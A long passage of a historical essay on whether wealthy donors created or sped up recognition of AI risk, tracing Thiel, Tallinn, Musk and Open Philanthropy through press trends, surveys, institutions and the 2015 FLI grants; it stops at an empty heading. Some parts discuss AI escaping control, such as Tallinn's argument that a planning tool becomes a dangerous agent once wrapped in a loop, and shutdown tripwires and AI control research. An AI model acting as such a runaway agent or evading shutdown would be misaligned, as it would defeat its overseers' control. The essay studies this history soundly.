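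Thiel is right that the group changed, but his dates don't fit well. Yudkowsky had already turned the institute towards the dangers of AI before Thiel gave anything. Its remedy for those dangers changed later. MIRI gave up its conferences for mathematical research in 2013, and in 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning to halt advanced AI altogether. Thiel may not have followed the group closely. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, wrote in the replies to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Thiel had joined the board of advisers in 2006, though Muehlhauser did not say which advisers he meant.

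It also suits Thiel to remember his grantees as builders who later became afraid of AI, since he invests in AI companies and opposes the restrictions those grantees now want. The 2007 appeal partly supports his account. If he was mainly paying to get AI built, any recognition of AI risk that resulted from his gifts was a by-product. That would not make the effect smaller, but it would count against the view that he saw a danger and set out to publicise it. He was not following fashion either, since concern about AI risk was not yet respectable in 2005.

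### Tallinn, Yudkowsky and DeepMind

Tallinn has usually said that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, when he was looking for something to do after Skype, and then sought Yudkowsky out. But Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020), writes that Tallinn first became concerned through his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, and that the same was true of Musk.

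MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), posted on 21 December, records the first gift from Tallinn with a known date, though he may have given smaller sums earlier. DeepMind's founders only started the company that year, and Kahn does not say when Tallinn invested. Kahn's version is possible, but Tallinn would have had to invest in DeepMind, become alarmed at what he saw there, and publicly back MIRI, all within a few months.

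Tallinn's own words from the time are stronger evidence. In May 2011 Karnofsky asked him by phone what useful work the Singularity Institute had produced, and they edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said that he knew little of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was "pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place". It had been the first group to do so, at least for him. He said this five months after the matching offer, long before anyone was writing profiles of him. Kahn's sentence is a reporter's background summary in an article about a different gift, and Tallinn's quotes in that article are about other things. The essays almost certainly came first.

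The order may have been the reverse of Kahn's. On the same call, Tallinn said that he did not expect the important discoveries to come from large technology companies, except possibly Google. He would look to neuroscientists and to start-ups working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of what a human mind can do. DeepMind was such a start-up, and a neuroscientist, Demis Hassabis, ran it. If Tallinn already held this view, he had good reason to buy a stake in DeepMind and keep watch on it.

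Tallinn gave because of the danger itself. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at ten per cent or more, and compared the situation to a terminal illness, where even a badly timed search for a cure is better than doing nothing. He thought the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expected far greater intelligence to change little, because human intelligence had transformed the planet within a hundred thousand years and wiped out many species as a side effect. He did not claim that experts agreed with him, saying that AI developers he had talked to were often unaware of the issue and that he could count only two to five research groups that took safety seriously. He said he could vouch for the institute's people as a programmer, but he did not offer their publications as a reason.

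Tallinn found almost nobody working on the problem, as one would expect if the patrons created the field. But one of the few groups that existed, the institute, had persuaded him without any help from him. When Karnofsky asked whether it should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn, a major donor, said that tools were clearly more valuable. He gave the example of "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly. He added that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, although more might let it widen the search for answers. The accounts for 2010 also suggest that a shortage of money was not what held the institute back.

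Thiel's money probably helped to pay for the writing that won over Tallinn, even if Thiel wanted something else from it. Yudkowsky wrote most of his best-known essays between 2006 and 2009, when Thiel was among the institute's largest donors. In a 2012 reply to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the organisation had managed it well, and that it survived until it found a good director only because it had enough funding. How much Thiel's money helped the writing is uncertain, because Yudkowsky was a compulsive writer who had posted his first essay on the subject in 1996, four years before he had an institute.

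### Musk's reasons in 2014 and 2015

Musk had bought shares in DeepMind before Google acquired it in January 2014. In June that year he told CNBC that he thought AI might turn out to be dangerous and had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, not to make money. If that was true, he was worried before he invested, and Kahn's account has the order wrong for Musk as well. But Musk had good reason to prefer this version, and nobody seems to have recorded what he thought when he bought the shares.

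In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Kahn names Bostrom as an influence on Musk, surely rightly, but Musk had been talking about the danger to CNBC before the book was on sale. The book seems to have supplied an argument and a respectable author for a worry he already had. None of the four patrons had founded Bostrom's institute, so his influence on Musk did not depend on them.

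When Musk announced his gift to FLI in January 2015, he gave a much milder reason. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and so was committing $10 million. On its face, this is a donor taking up a concern that experts had already accepted.

There are two reasons not to take Musk's explanation quite at face value. First, he had been saying far more alarming things for at least seven months, so the researchers had not persuaded him of the danger. Nor had they endorsed his version of it, since their open letter did not repeat his talk of demons. Second, the letter came out of a conference that FLI had organised with MIRI's help, and Tallinn had backed both organisations. The researchers chose to sign, but people backed by patrons collected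 the signatures.

The remark probably explains the timing of the gift. A donor who wants to pay for research needs researchers who are willing to do it, and before January 2015 few outside MIRI and FHI had said publicly that they were. The letter gave Musk a list of willing researchers and let him present his gift as support for science rather than as another warning from a billionaire.

### Karnofsky's objections

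For Open Philanthropy, the detailed testimony comes from Karnofsky rather than the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. His account is a reasonable substitute because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few individuals, including him, great influence over its choice of causes. However, it does not establish what Moskovitz and Tuna themselves found convincing.

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, from people who later became part of effective altruism. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. However, he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to send money.

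In the comments, Karnofsky explained that the case for donating felt like Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. By a naive calculation of expected value, you should hand over the wallet, however unlikely the stranger's story. Karnofsky did not object to acting on small probabilities when he trusted the numbers. But he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, and he suspected that the human mind cannot assign a low enough probability to a vague story. Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, answered that a single vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people still think it worth casting. Beckstead later worked at FHI and then for Open Philanthropy.

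Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn in 2011 shows more precisely where he disagreed. After the phone call, they argued by email for a month. Karnofsky imagined a very capable AI that worked like Google Maps. The user would say what they wanted, and the program would go through the possible actions, predict the result of each from a fixed body of data, score the results, display the best plan, and stop. Since it would only display a plan, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car, Karnofsky saw no reason why it would seize resources or rewrite itself.

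Tallinn replied that there were three possibilities. If the program could not predict the effects of changes to its own code better than its makers could, it was not much of a superintelligence. If it could and made the changes, it would be the runaway machine the institute feared. If it could but refrained, the arrangement would be unstable, because anybody could attach a trivial second program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that asks which data, sent over the internet, would leave the least oxygen in the atmosphere.

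Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous. He was more afraid of its owner, who might use it to design weapons and take over the world, and he did not see how research into friendly goals would help with that. The two men were therefore closer than they sound. Both thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they differed over whether the institute was working on the right part of the problem. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the phone call and doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened.)

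In one of these emails, Karnofsky said that changing his mind would take either a persuasive argument on the substance or a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. The email is unusually good evidence because he could not have known then that anyone would compare it with the reasons he gave later.

A year later, in 2012, Karnofsky published his criticisms in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It begins by setting out the institute's argument that there is some chance of an AGI within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and would try to get the highest score it could. Nobody would be able to stop it, so its scoring rule would have to fit reasonably well with what people want, or it would in effect wipe them out.

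Karnofsky attacked the second step with his Google Maps example, which he now used to distinguish a "tool" from an "agent". In this part, reprinted in the post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he noted that the software planned routes far better than he could without trying to maximise anything. He also complained that the institute had few achievements and, most important to him, no impressive endorsements. He assumed that computer scientists with the relevant knowledge had a strong argument against the institute but were not bothering to make it, and his best guess was that it resembled his own.

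The institute took Karnofsky's criticism well. Muehlhauser conceded that his objections were either correct, especially about past management, or incorrect but never properly answered in writing. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics would not be much easier to get right for a tool than for an agent. A systems administrator made the most practical objection in the replies, saying that tools turned into agents all the time in his job. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act so that it needed less of his attention.

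### What changed his mind

By September 2016 Karnofsky had gone from sceptic to advocate. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises the change, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes it at greater length. Both centre on the question of why so few people with relevant expertise shared MIRI's concern.

He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no argument against the risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious if they talked about it. He was not yet enthusiastic about MIRI itself, and notes of a meeting that October record him pressing its staff on who was doing what (Open Philanthropy 2013). In January 2014 he began investigating the subject, and over the next few months he and his colleagues published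 notes of interviews with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. That June he wrote that the lack of activity on AI risk was probably not due to justified confidence, and that if he was right he hoped to make it a priority.

*Superintelligence* came out weeks later, and Karnofsky says the reaction to it changed his view more dramatically than anything else did. He had skimmed the book beforehand and found much the same message that MIRI had been repeating without success, but expressed more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead, it got a great deal of praise, and Russell publicly agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The critics' arguments struck Karnofsky as weak, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents, though this was the time for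 experts to raise it if it had been their unstated objection.

He then paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Open Philanthropy sent people to it, and their reports convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He did not think the open letter endorsed Bostrom's argument. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority.

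The note from June 2014 slightly complicates this account. Karnofsky was already leaning towards making AI risk a priority by then, before the book came out and before the Puerto Rico meeting. Private conversations in San Francisco may have influenced him more than these public events. The events are easier to cite and to defend to readers who were not present at the conversations.

Neither of Karnofsky's conditions from 2011 was fully met. No expert consensus had formed in favour of the institute's views. He decided instead that there were no experts to wait for, because no academic field was devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Nobody he knew of had thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. This conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the standard much easier to meet, since experts may also ignore a claim because they think it doesn't merit their time.

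Open Philanthropy's 2015 research summary, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has the same weakness. It argues that if the signatories of the open letter meant to support research on losing control of AI, that is a reason to take the danger seriously. If they signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the question were failing to do so, which is also a reason for concern. This argument should not count for much, because it reaches the same conclusion in either case.

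Karnofsky had better reasons than that one. He and his colleagues looked for sophisticated opponents and found mostly people attacking scenarios in which conscious machines come to hate us. Bostrom's point, however, was that a machine could do great harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal. The 2015 summary adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection had little time to improve on the minds of our recent ancestors, so the gain in intelligence may have been small on some absolute scale, yet it left other species at our mercy. The summary also lists doubts, including the possibility that useful tools will come before dangerous agents, and notes that chess programs took decades to progress from matching strong players to beating everyone.

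Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's old objection. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he came to think that this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also been counting on being able to see how a program reached its answers, and deep learning, which trains large networks on data, made that very hard. This was close to the substantive persuasion he had asked for in 2011, but it did not come from Tallinn or Yudkowsky, and no patron of AI risk had paid for most of the research.

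Early in 2015 Karnofsky also worried that he might be too late. The book, the letter and Musk's gift might have convinced others at the same time as they convinced him, in which case the subject no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money. He spent the year investigating whether it did. Open Philanthropy studied FLI's call for proposals and decided to contribute, and it hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. In May 2016 he published *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, the post Open Philanthropy referred readers to for its reasons for choosing the cause. In it he argued that AI risk was important, neglected and open to progress, and put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more.

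Open Philanthropy checked more openly than most donors whether it was following a crowd. The check also makes it hard to classify. Its belief followed the public recognition of AI risk in 2014 and early 2015, but it gave because it judged that this recognition had not yet brought in enough money or people.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016 partly to reward past work. It had strong reservations about MIRI's research, but its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the problem early and at length. They also thought MIRI had often expressed itself in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid to be associated with it. If they were right on both counts, the organisation that Thiel and Tallinn had supported both spread the idea of AI risk and slowed its acceptance among researchers.

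### Weighing the donors' word

Karnofsky's account is the most reliable of the four because readers can check it against what he wrote before he knew how things would turn out. The 2010 post and the 2011 emails agree with his later description of his early views, including the parts that do him little credit. His later testimony needs more caution because of his ties to Anthropic. By 2023 his wife was its president, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours disclosed when it interviewed him, along with the fact that Open Philanthropy was the charity's largest funder. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). His 2016 account predates the company, but he was not a detached observer even then. He shared a house with Beckstead, and he admits that a changing social circle played a part. He calls that part minor,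 but people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them.

All four donors had the idea, or at least an interest in it, before they gave. This rules out the crudest version of the claim that money created recognition, in which rich men invented a fear and hired people to share it. Money may still have contributed in a subtler way, because several of the people who persuaded the donors were already supported by donations. The Atkinses supported Yudkowsky before he met Thiel, Thiel was helping to support him by the time Tallinn read the essays, and Tallinn had helped to found the organisation whose conference settled Karnofsky's doubts.

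Donors can also describe their motives honestly while knowing very little about what their gifts achieved. Tallinn could say why he backed the institute, but not whether its staff would have carried on without him. We do not hear from the rich people who read the same essays and found them interesting but did not give. If there were many, the four patrons were unusual and would have been hard to replace. If there were few, perhaps because hardly anyone with money had yet come across the argument, another donor like Tallinn might have appeared a year or two later.

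## When recognition rose, measured against when money arrived

If the patrons' money created or sped up recognition of AI risk, recognition should have grown after the money came. The main gifts have fairly firm dates. Thiel made his first matching offer in December 2005, and Tallinn his in December 2010. Musk announced his pledge in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy added to it that summer. Recognition is harder to date because hardly anyone was measuring it at the time. Most later studies measure something related, such as interest in AI of any kind, and the few that measure fear of AI directly rely on small numbers.

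### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the longest record of press coverage. (Horvitz had convened the 2008 panel on AI's future.) They collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how closely it concerned AI and how hopeful it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One fear on the list was loss of control, illustrated by Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

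The share of articles mentioning AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. Hopeful articles outnumbered gloomy ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

That tripling rests on few articles. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. They also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. The mistakes probably don't explain the whole increase, since there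 is no obvious reason for workers to make more of them with recent articles, but they make it unwise to conclude much from any single year.

The fear also predated the patrons. In the late 1980s, when nobody was paying for work on AI risk, it already had up to a third of its later share of AI coverage. *The Terminator* had come out in 1984. In April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a long warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy. So money did not create this fear in the press, although much of what the workers marked may have been closer to science fiction than to the arguments of Wiener and Good. Those two had had little influence on the newspaper. Fast and Horvitz searched its article summaries from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977, twelve years after Good's paper.

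Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the 2009 rise is unclear. They note that it followed new successes with neural networks in language and perception, and a front-page story about a meeting of Horvitz's panel at Asilomar. One article from that year describes computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by progress, debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had an interest in thinking his own meeting mattered, but he and Fast mention it only as one possible cause. There is no sign that any of the four patrons paid for the panel.

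One newspaper is a narrow basis for judging public opinion, so Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to find the same fear in posts on the discussion site Reddit. The posts showed a similar trend from 2010 to 2015, but they are not fully independent evidence, because people on Reddit often discuss what they have just read in the news. Opinion polls would be better evidence, but the ones Fast and Horvitz cite date from 2015 and 2016, after Musk's pledge, and pollsters had not asked the same questions earlier.

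### What AI researchers wrote

The first dated sign of recognition among researchers is the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which cited Yudkowsky in December 2009, four years after Thiel's first gift and a year before Tallinn's. Thiel's money had been supporting Yudkowsky's employer for some time by then, but the citation was most likely to Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection co-edited by Bostrom. Timelines Wiki dates his work for that book to 2005. If those dates are right, Yudkowsky had done most of the work before Thiel's first cheque arrived, and it took four years to reach students. The Atkinses were probably paying him at the time, so they may deserve some credit, though they are not among the four donors.

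Counts of papers cover many more people than a textbook citation, which shows what two authors thought worth mentioning. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for work published from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were on topic. They found a significant increase in activity since 2015, which seems consistent with the idea that Musk's money prompted the growth.

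The topic was very broad, however, and included privacy, fairness and explainability (making a program's decisions understandable to people). Explainability contributed most of the growth. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and more than 900 papers carried the keyword "fuzzy systems", an engineering technique with no particular connection to catastrophe. The subjects closest to AI risk, such as value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want) and interruptibility (getting it to let people switch it off), were much smaller. Juric and colleagues describe value alignment as growing suddenly from relative obscurity, but attribute most of the growth in the larger subjects to practical uses of AI in fields such as medicine and transport.

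Musk's grants also came too late to start a rise in 2015. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, FLI announced the recipients on 1 July 2015 and paid out the money on 1 September. Researchers can't usually hire a student, do the work and publish it in the four months that were left in the year. The grants could have contributed to growth from 2016 onwards.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which examines 13 leading AI conferences from 2000 to 2024, finds that the number of papers began to grow faster in all subfields after 2015 and that citations began to accelerate after 2013. Deep learning and the spread of large open datasets are the likely reasons. Safety papers would therefore have multiplied even if researchers had been no more interested in safety than before. To tell whether interest grew, one has to look at the share of AI papers that were about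 safety rather than the number.

The figures strongly suggest that the money of 2015 to 2017 did not quickly change researchers' priorities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies papers that major conferences accepted from 2020 onwards. It finds 34 on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, five years after Musk made his pledge and three years after Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. That year there were 318 papers on AI ethics, more than nine times as many, though the four patrons were not mainly funding ethics. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers, or 6.4 per cent of the total. Most of the increase therefore came after 2020, in the years when language models became famous.

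Conference papers may be a poor place to look for the early effects of patronage. Much of the work that Thiel and Tallinn supported appeared as essays on blogs, and Juric and colleagues complain of the same thing across the whole subject. The people who took up the subject between 2015 and 2017 may also have trained many of those who published after 2020. I find the argument about training more persuasive than the one about blogs, but it requires a lag of five years or more, and a longer lag leaves more time for other causes to have contributed.

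The fullest bibliography of research on AI risk, which dates from 2020, aims for complete coverage only from 2016, and only of some 360 works connected with 17 organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI and OpenAI. A paper qualifies if one of these organisations employed an author or if the paper acknowledges funding from one of them. The count would therefore rise with funding even if researchers had only added an acknowledgement to papers they were going to write anyway. The bibliography is a useful guide to what the organisations produced, but it can't be used to test whether their funding led to more research.

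### What AI researchers believed

Two surveys from about the right time recorded researchers' views directly. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The 170 who replied gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Among the most cited authors, the average was 8 per cent. In 2016 a group that included two researchers from AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median answer among the 352 who replied was a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI risks.

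Musk made his pledge between these two surveys, which show no sign that researchers had become more worried. But the surveys are hard to compare because they asked different people differently worded questions, and because a few very high answers affect an average more than a median. The earlier survey gives firmer evidence that, before Musk or Open Philanthropy had given anything, the leading AI researchers who answered Bostrom and Müller already thought the danger was more than negligible. However, most of the 100 did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question.

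Patrons were also involved in measuring recognition. Bostrom's institute was a centre of the concern, and AI Impacts started in 2014 with money that came through MIRI. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, published a survey in reply to Bostrom's and argued that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in November that Bostrom's book did not depend on such machines arriving soon. They were right on that point, since Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Still, the exchange shows that researchers were openly divided nearly two years after the open letter.

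### New institutions, with and without the patrons

The next table groups the organisations in *Timeline of AI safety* that were wholly or partly concerned with the risks of AI by whether they began with the patrons' backing. An organisation counts as patron-backed if one of the four patrons helped to found it or if their money reached it, directly or through another charity, within about a year of its founding.

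| Period | Began without the four patrons | Patron-backed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2010 | Singularity Institute, FHI | None |
| 2011 to 2013 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Oxford's programme on future technology, Foundational Research Institute | CSER |
| 2014 to 2017 | Stanford's hundred-year study, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Partnership on AI | FLI, AI Impacts, Strategic AI Research Centre, OpenAI, Centre for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, FHI's programme on the governance of AI |

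Some of these placements are debatable. People connected with CSER proposed the Leverhulme Centre, Bostrom directed the Oxford programme as well as FHI, and large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, which dealt with AI's social effects in general. Moving one or two names would not change the pattern much.

Two institutions appeared without the patrons' money in the first eleven years, three in the next three years and three in the four years after that, so the pace picked up around 2011 and then stayed at roughly one a year. Over the same periods, the number of new patron-backed institutions went from none to one to seven. The increase after 2014 came almost entirely from the patrons' giving, but the slower growth that began about three years earlier did not depend on them. This pattern fits the view that the patrons sped up the recognition of AI risk better than the view that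 they created it. Some founders of the seven might have found other money, however, in which case the middle column understates how many institutions would have appeared without the patrons.

### The first official reports

Governments were the last to recognize AI risk. In June 2016 the White House's science office co-sponsored the public day of a workshop on the safety and control of AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Horvitz took part, as did officials from the science office and an American intelligence research agency. In August Barack Obama discussed AI risk with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. The White House released two reports on AI on 12 October. The main one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the possibility of superintelligent machines but concludes that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy.

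This recognition was limited. The report treated the argument as worth answering, but answered that governments should deal with nearer problems first. By a stricter standard, governments recognised AI risk only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and 28 countries signed a declaration.

Money most clearly came before recognition in academic work on AI policy. Juric and colleagues find no significant amount of this work until 2018, followed by two years of strong growth. About a year earlier, Open Philanthropy had awarded $1.5 million for work on AI governance at the University of California, Los Angeles, in May 2017, and about $300,000 to Yale for research on the global politics of AI that July. But grants to two universities can hardly explain growth across the literature, and by 2018 many governments were drafting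 AI strategies, which gave scholars plenty to write about.

### Which came first, and by how long

The next table compares, in years, the clearest dates of recognition with the first known gifts from Thiel and Tallinn and with Musk's pledge. A minus sign means recognition came before the money.

| Level | Sign of recognition | After Thiel | After Tallinn | After Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | AI coverage in the New York Times starts to climb (late 2009) | 4 | −1 | −5 |
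| Researchers | Standard textbook cites Yudkowsky (December 2009) | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| Institutions | Institutions unconnected with the patrons begin to appear more often (2011) | 5 to 6 | 0 to 1 | −4 to −3 |
| Governments | White House report considers superintelligence (October 2016) | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Researchers | Safety papers start to climb from 0.5 per cent of the total (after 2020) | 15 | 10 | 6 |
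| Governments | First international summit (November 2023) | 18 | 13 | 9 |

Press coverage began to rise in late 2009, about five years before Musk's pledge and nearly six before FLI paid its first grants from it, so his gift cannot have started the rise. It could have made the rise steeper, but the New York Times data stop in May 2016, 16 months after the pledge. That leaves only one complete year, 2015, to compare with earlier years, and Musk was in the news that year for his warnings as well as his money.

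Thiel's first gift, by contrast, came four years before the press coverage changed. His gifts with known dates through 2009 total $225,000, a very small sum to credit with changing a national newspaper's coverage. If he contributed, it was probably through the Singularity Summit, which had been popularizing the idea of an intelligence explosion since 2006. Horvitz's panel discussed that idea, so its members may have met partly in response to claims the Summit had helped spread. Thiel could plausibly have influenced the front-page story this way, but nobody has shown that the panel would not have met without him.

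### A compilation of 323 events

In July 2026 a researcher compared funding and research more systematically, using 323 dated events in AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026 and yearly counts of preprints. The main conclusion was that one tends to follow the other by years. If this held up to 2017, it would count against any simple account in which donors paid and researchers then appeared.

The compilation is of little use for that period, though. It lists only nine events from 2005 to 2013 and almost no money before 2014, so it appears to miss Thiel's gifts and the Tallinn–Evans matching challenge. Taken at face value, its figures would give the impression that FHI and MIRI worked on AI for nearly a decade with almost no funding. Its preprint counts begin in 2015, so it also has no series of papers to compare with funding in the nine years between Thiel's first gift and Musk's pledge.

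Its most striking figure is that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, has about 37 times as many preprints as one would predict from its roughly $1 million in grants. The calculation divides papers by grant dollars for each line of research and compares the result with the average for the field. This doesn't measure timing either, since the result would be the same whether the money arrived before the papers or after them. The grant total also leaves out the salaries of the many interpretability researchers who work at companies.

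A few of the yearly series give evidence on timing, but only for years after 2017. Grants for AI control, which tries to keep systems safe even if they are working against their users, began in 2021, before the number of papers rose. Nearly all the grants for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, date from 2024 and 2025, although specialist groups had been doing such tests since 2022. Because the money came first in only one of these cases, there seems to be no general rule to apply to the earlier years.

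### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

There are very few gifts, and they are spaced so that coincidences are easy to find. The first gifts from Thiel, Tallinn and Musk came four or five years apart, so every year from 2006 to 2019 falls within five years of one of them. A rise in recognition at any time in that period would have followed one of these gifts, and a historian who is free to choose the delay can always find a donor to credit. The press coverage of 2009, for example, can be credited to Thiel if the historian allows a delay of four years, but to no donor if the historian allows only one.

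Funding can also have an effect before it is paid. Researchers who expect a rich donor to fund a subject may start talking about it early, and a gift makes news when it is announced, before any money is spent. Musk's pledge probably had some of its effect in January 2015, months before FLI chose any grantees. So the six years between the turn in press coverage and the first grants are good evidence about what started the rise, but the payment dates are much weaker evidence about how reputations changed in 2015.

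The patrons also generated publicity themselves. A 2015 New York Times article that Fast and Horvitz quote explains AI's dangers by describing what worries "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". The workers who labeled articles for their study would have marked it as a sign of public concern, although Musk was a donor. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential threat, and a week later Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible. Newspapers would surely have reported Musk's views even if he had never given FLI anything, because his companies had made him famous. Part of what looks like the effect of his patronage was therefore the effect of his fame.

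Progress in deep learning could have drawn donors and everyone else to AI risk at the same time. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in a major image-recognition contest, and citations of AI research began to accelerate the following year. Public warnings followed in 2014. Bostrom's book came out in the summer, Musk made his remarks in October, and on 2 December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race. The film *Ex Machina* came out two weeks later. The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and Musk's pledge all came in January 2015. At the end of that month Bill Gates said that he was concerned too, and in February Sam Altman, who would co-found OpenAI with Musk, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Only about eight months passed between Bostrom's book and Altman's statement, so a yearly count of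 articles or papers cannot separate the effect of the pledge from that of the book, the film or Hawking's warning. Most of the warnings also came before the pledge and cost the patrons nothing.

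## The 2015 grant competition and its funder's evaluation

The research that Musk's pledge paid for is better evidence than the dates. In 2015 FLI used the first part of the money to hold an open competition for research proposals, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Two years later Open Philanthropy published an estimate of what would have happened without its grant. None of the other patrons did this for their early gifts.

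### The rules

Only $6 million of Musk's $10 million was for this round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the page where Open Philanthropy first explained its contribution, FLI also had to spread Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it almost impossible to spend the full $6 million. For example, if $400,000 of the first year's $2 million went to one-year projects, and the other projects needed $1.6 million in each of the next two years, FLI would have $800,000 left that it couldn't give to anyone.

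The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out the other rules. Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March 2015, about six weeks after Musk announced his gift. Those who passed the first round had until 17 May to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed confidentially. A panel ranked the proposals in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. Universities could take no more than 15 per cent for overheads such as buildings and administration, much less than American universities usually charge.

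FLI wanted research that would make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more powerful, and judged proposals by their expected benefit per dollar. It also tried to fund work that would not otherwise be funded because it was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable. FLI told applicants that projects well suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, or from DARPA, the American military's research agency.

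FLI advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but after the first round it told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy's staff spoke to several applicants who were considering withdrawing because such a small grant hardly justified writing a long proposal. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small was partly to blame, and that it might also explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. If so, that pressure deterred some of the mainstream researchers the competition most needed to attract.

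### The 37 awards

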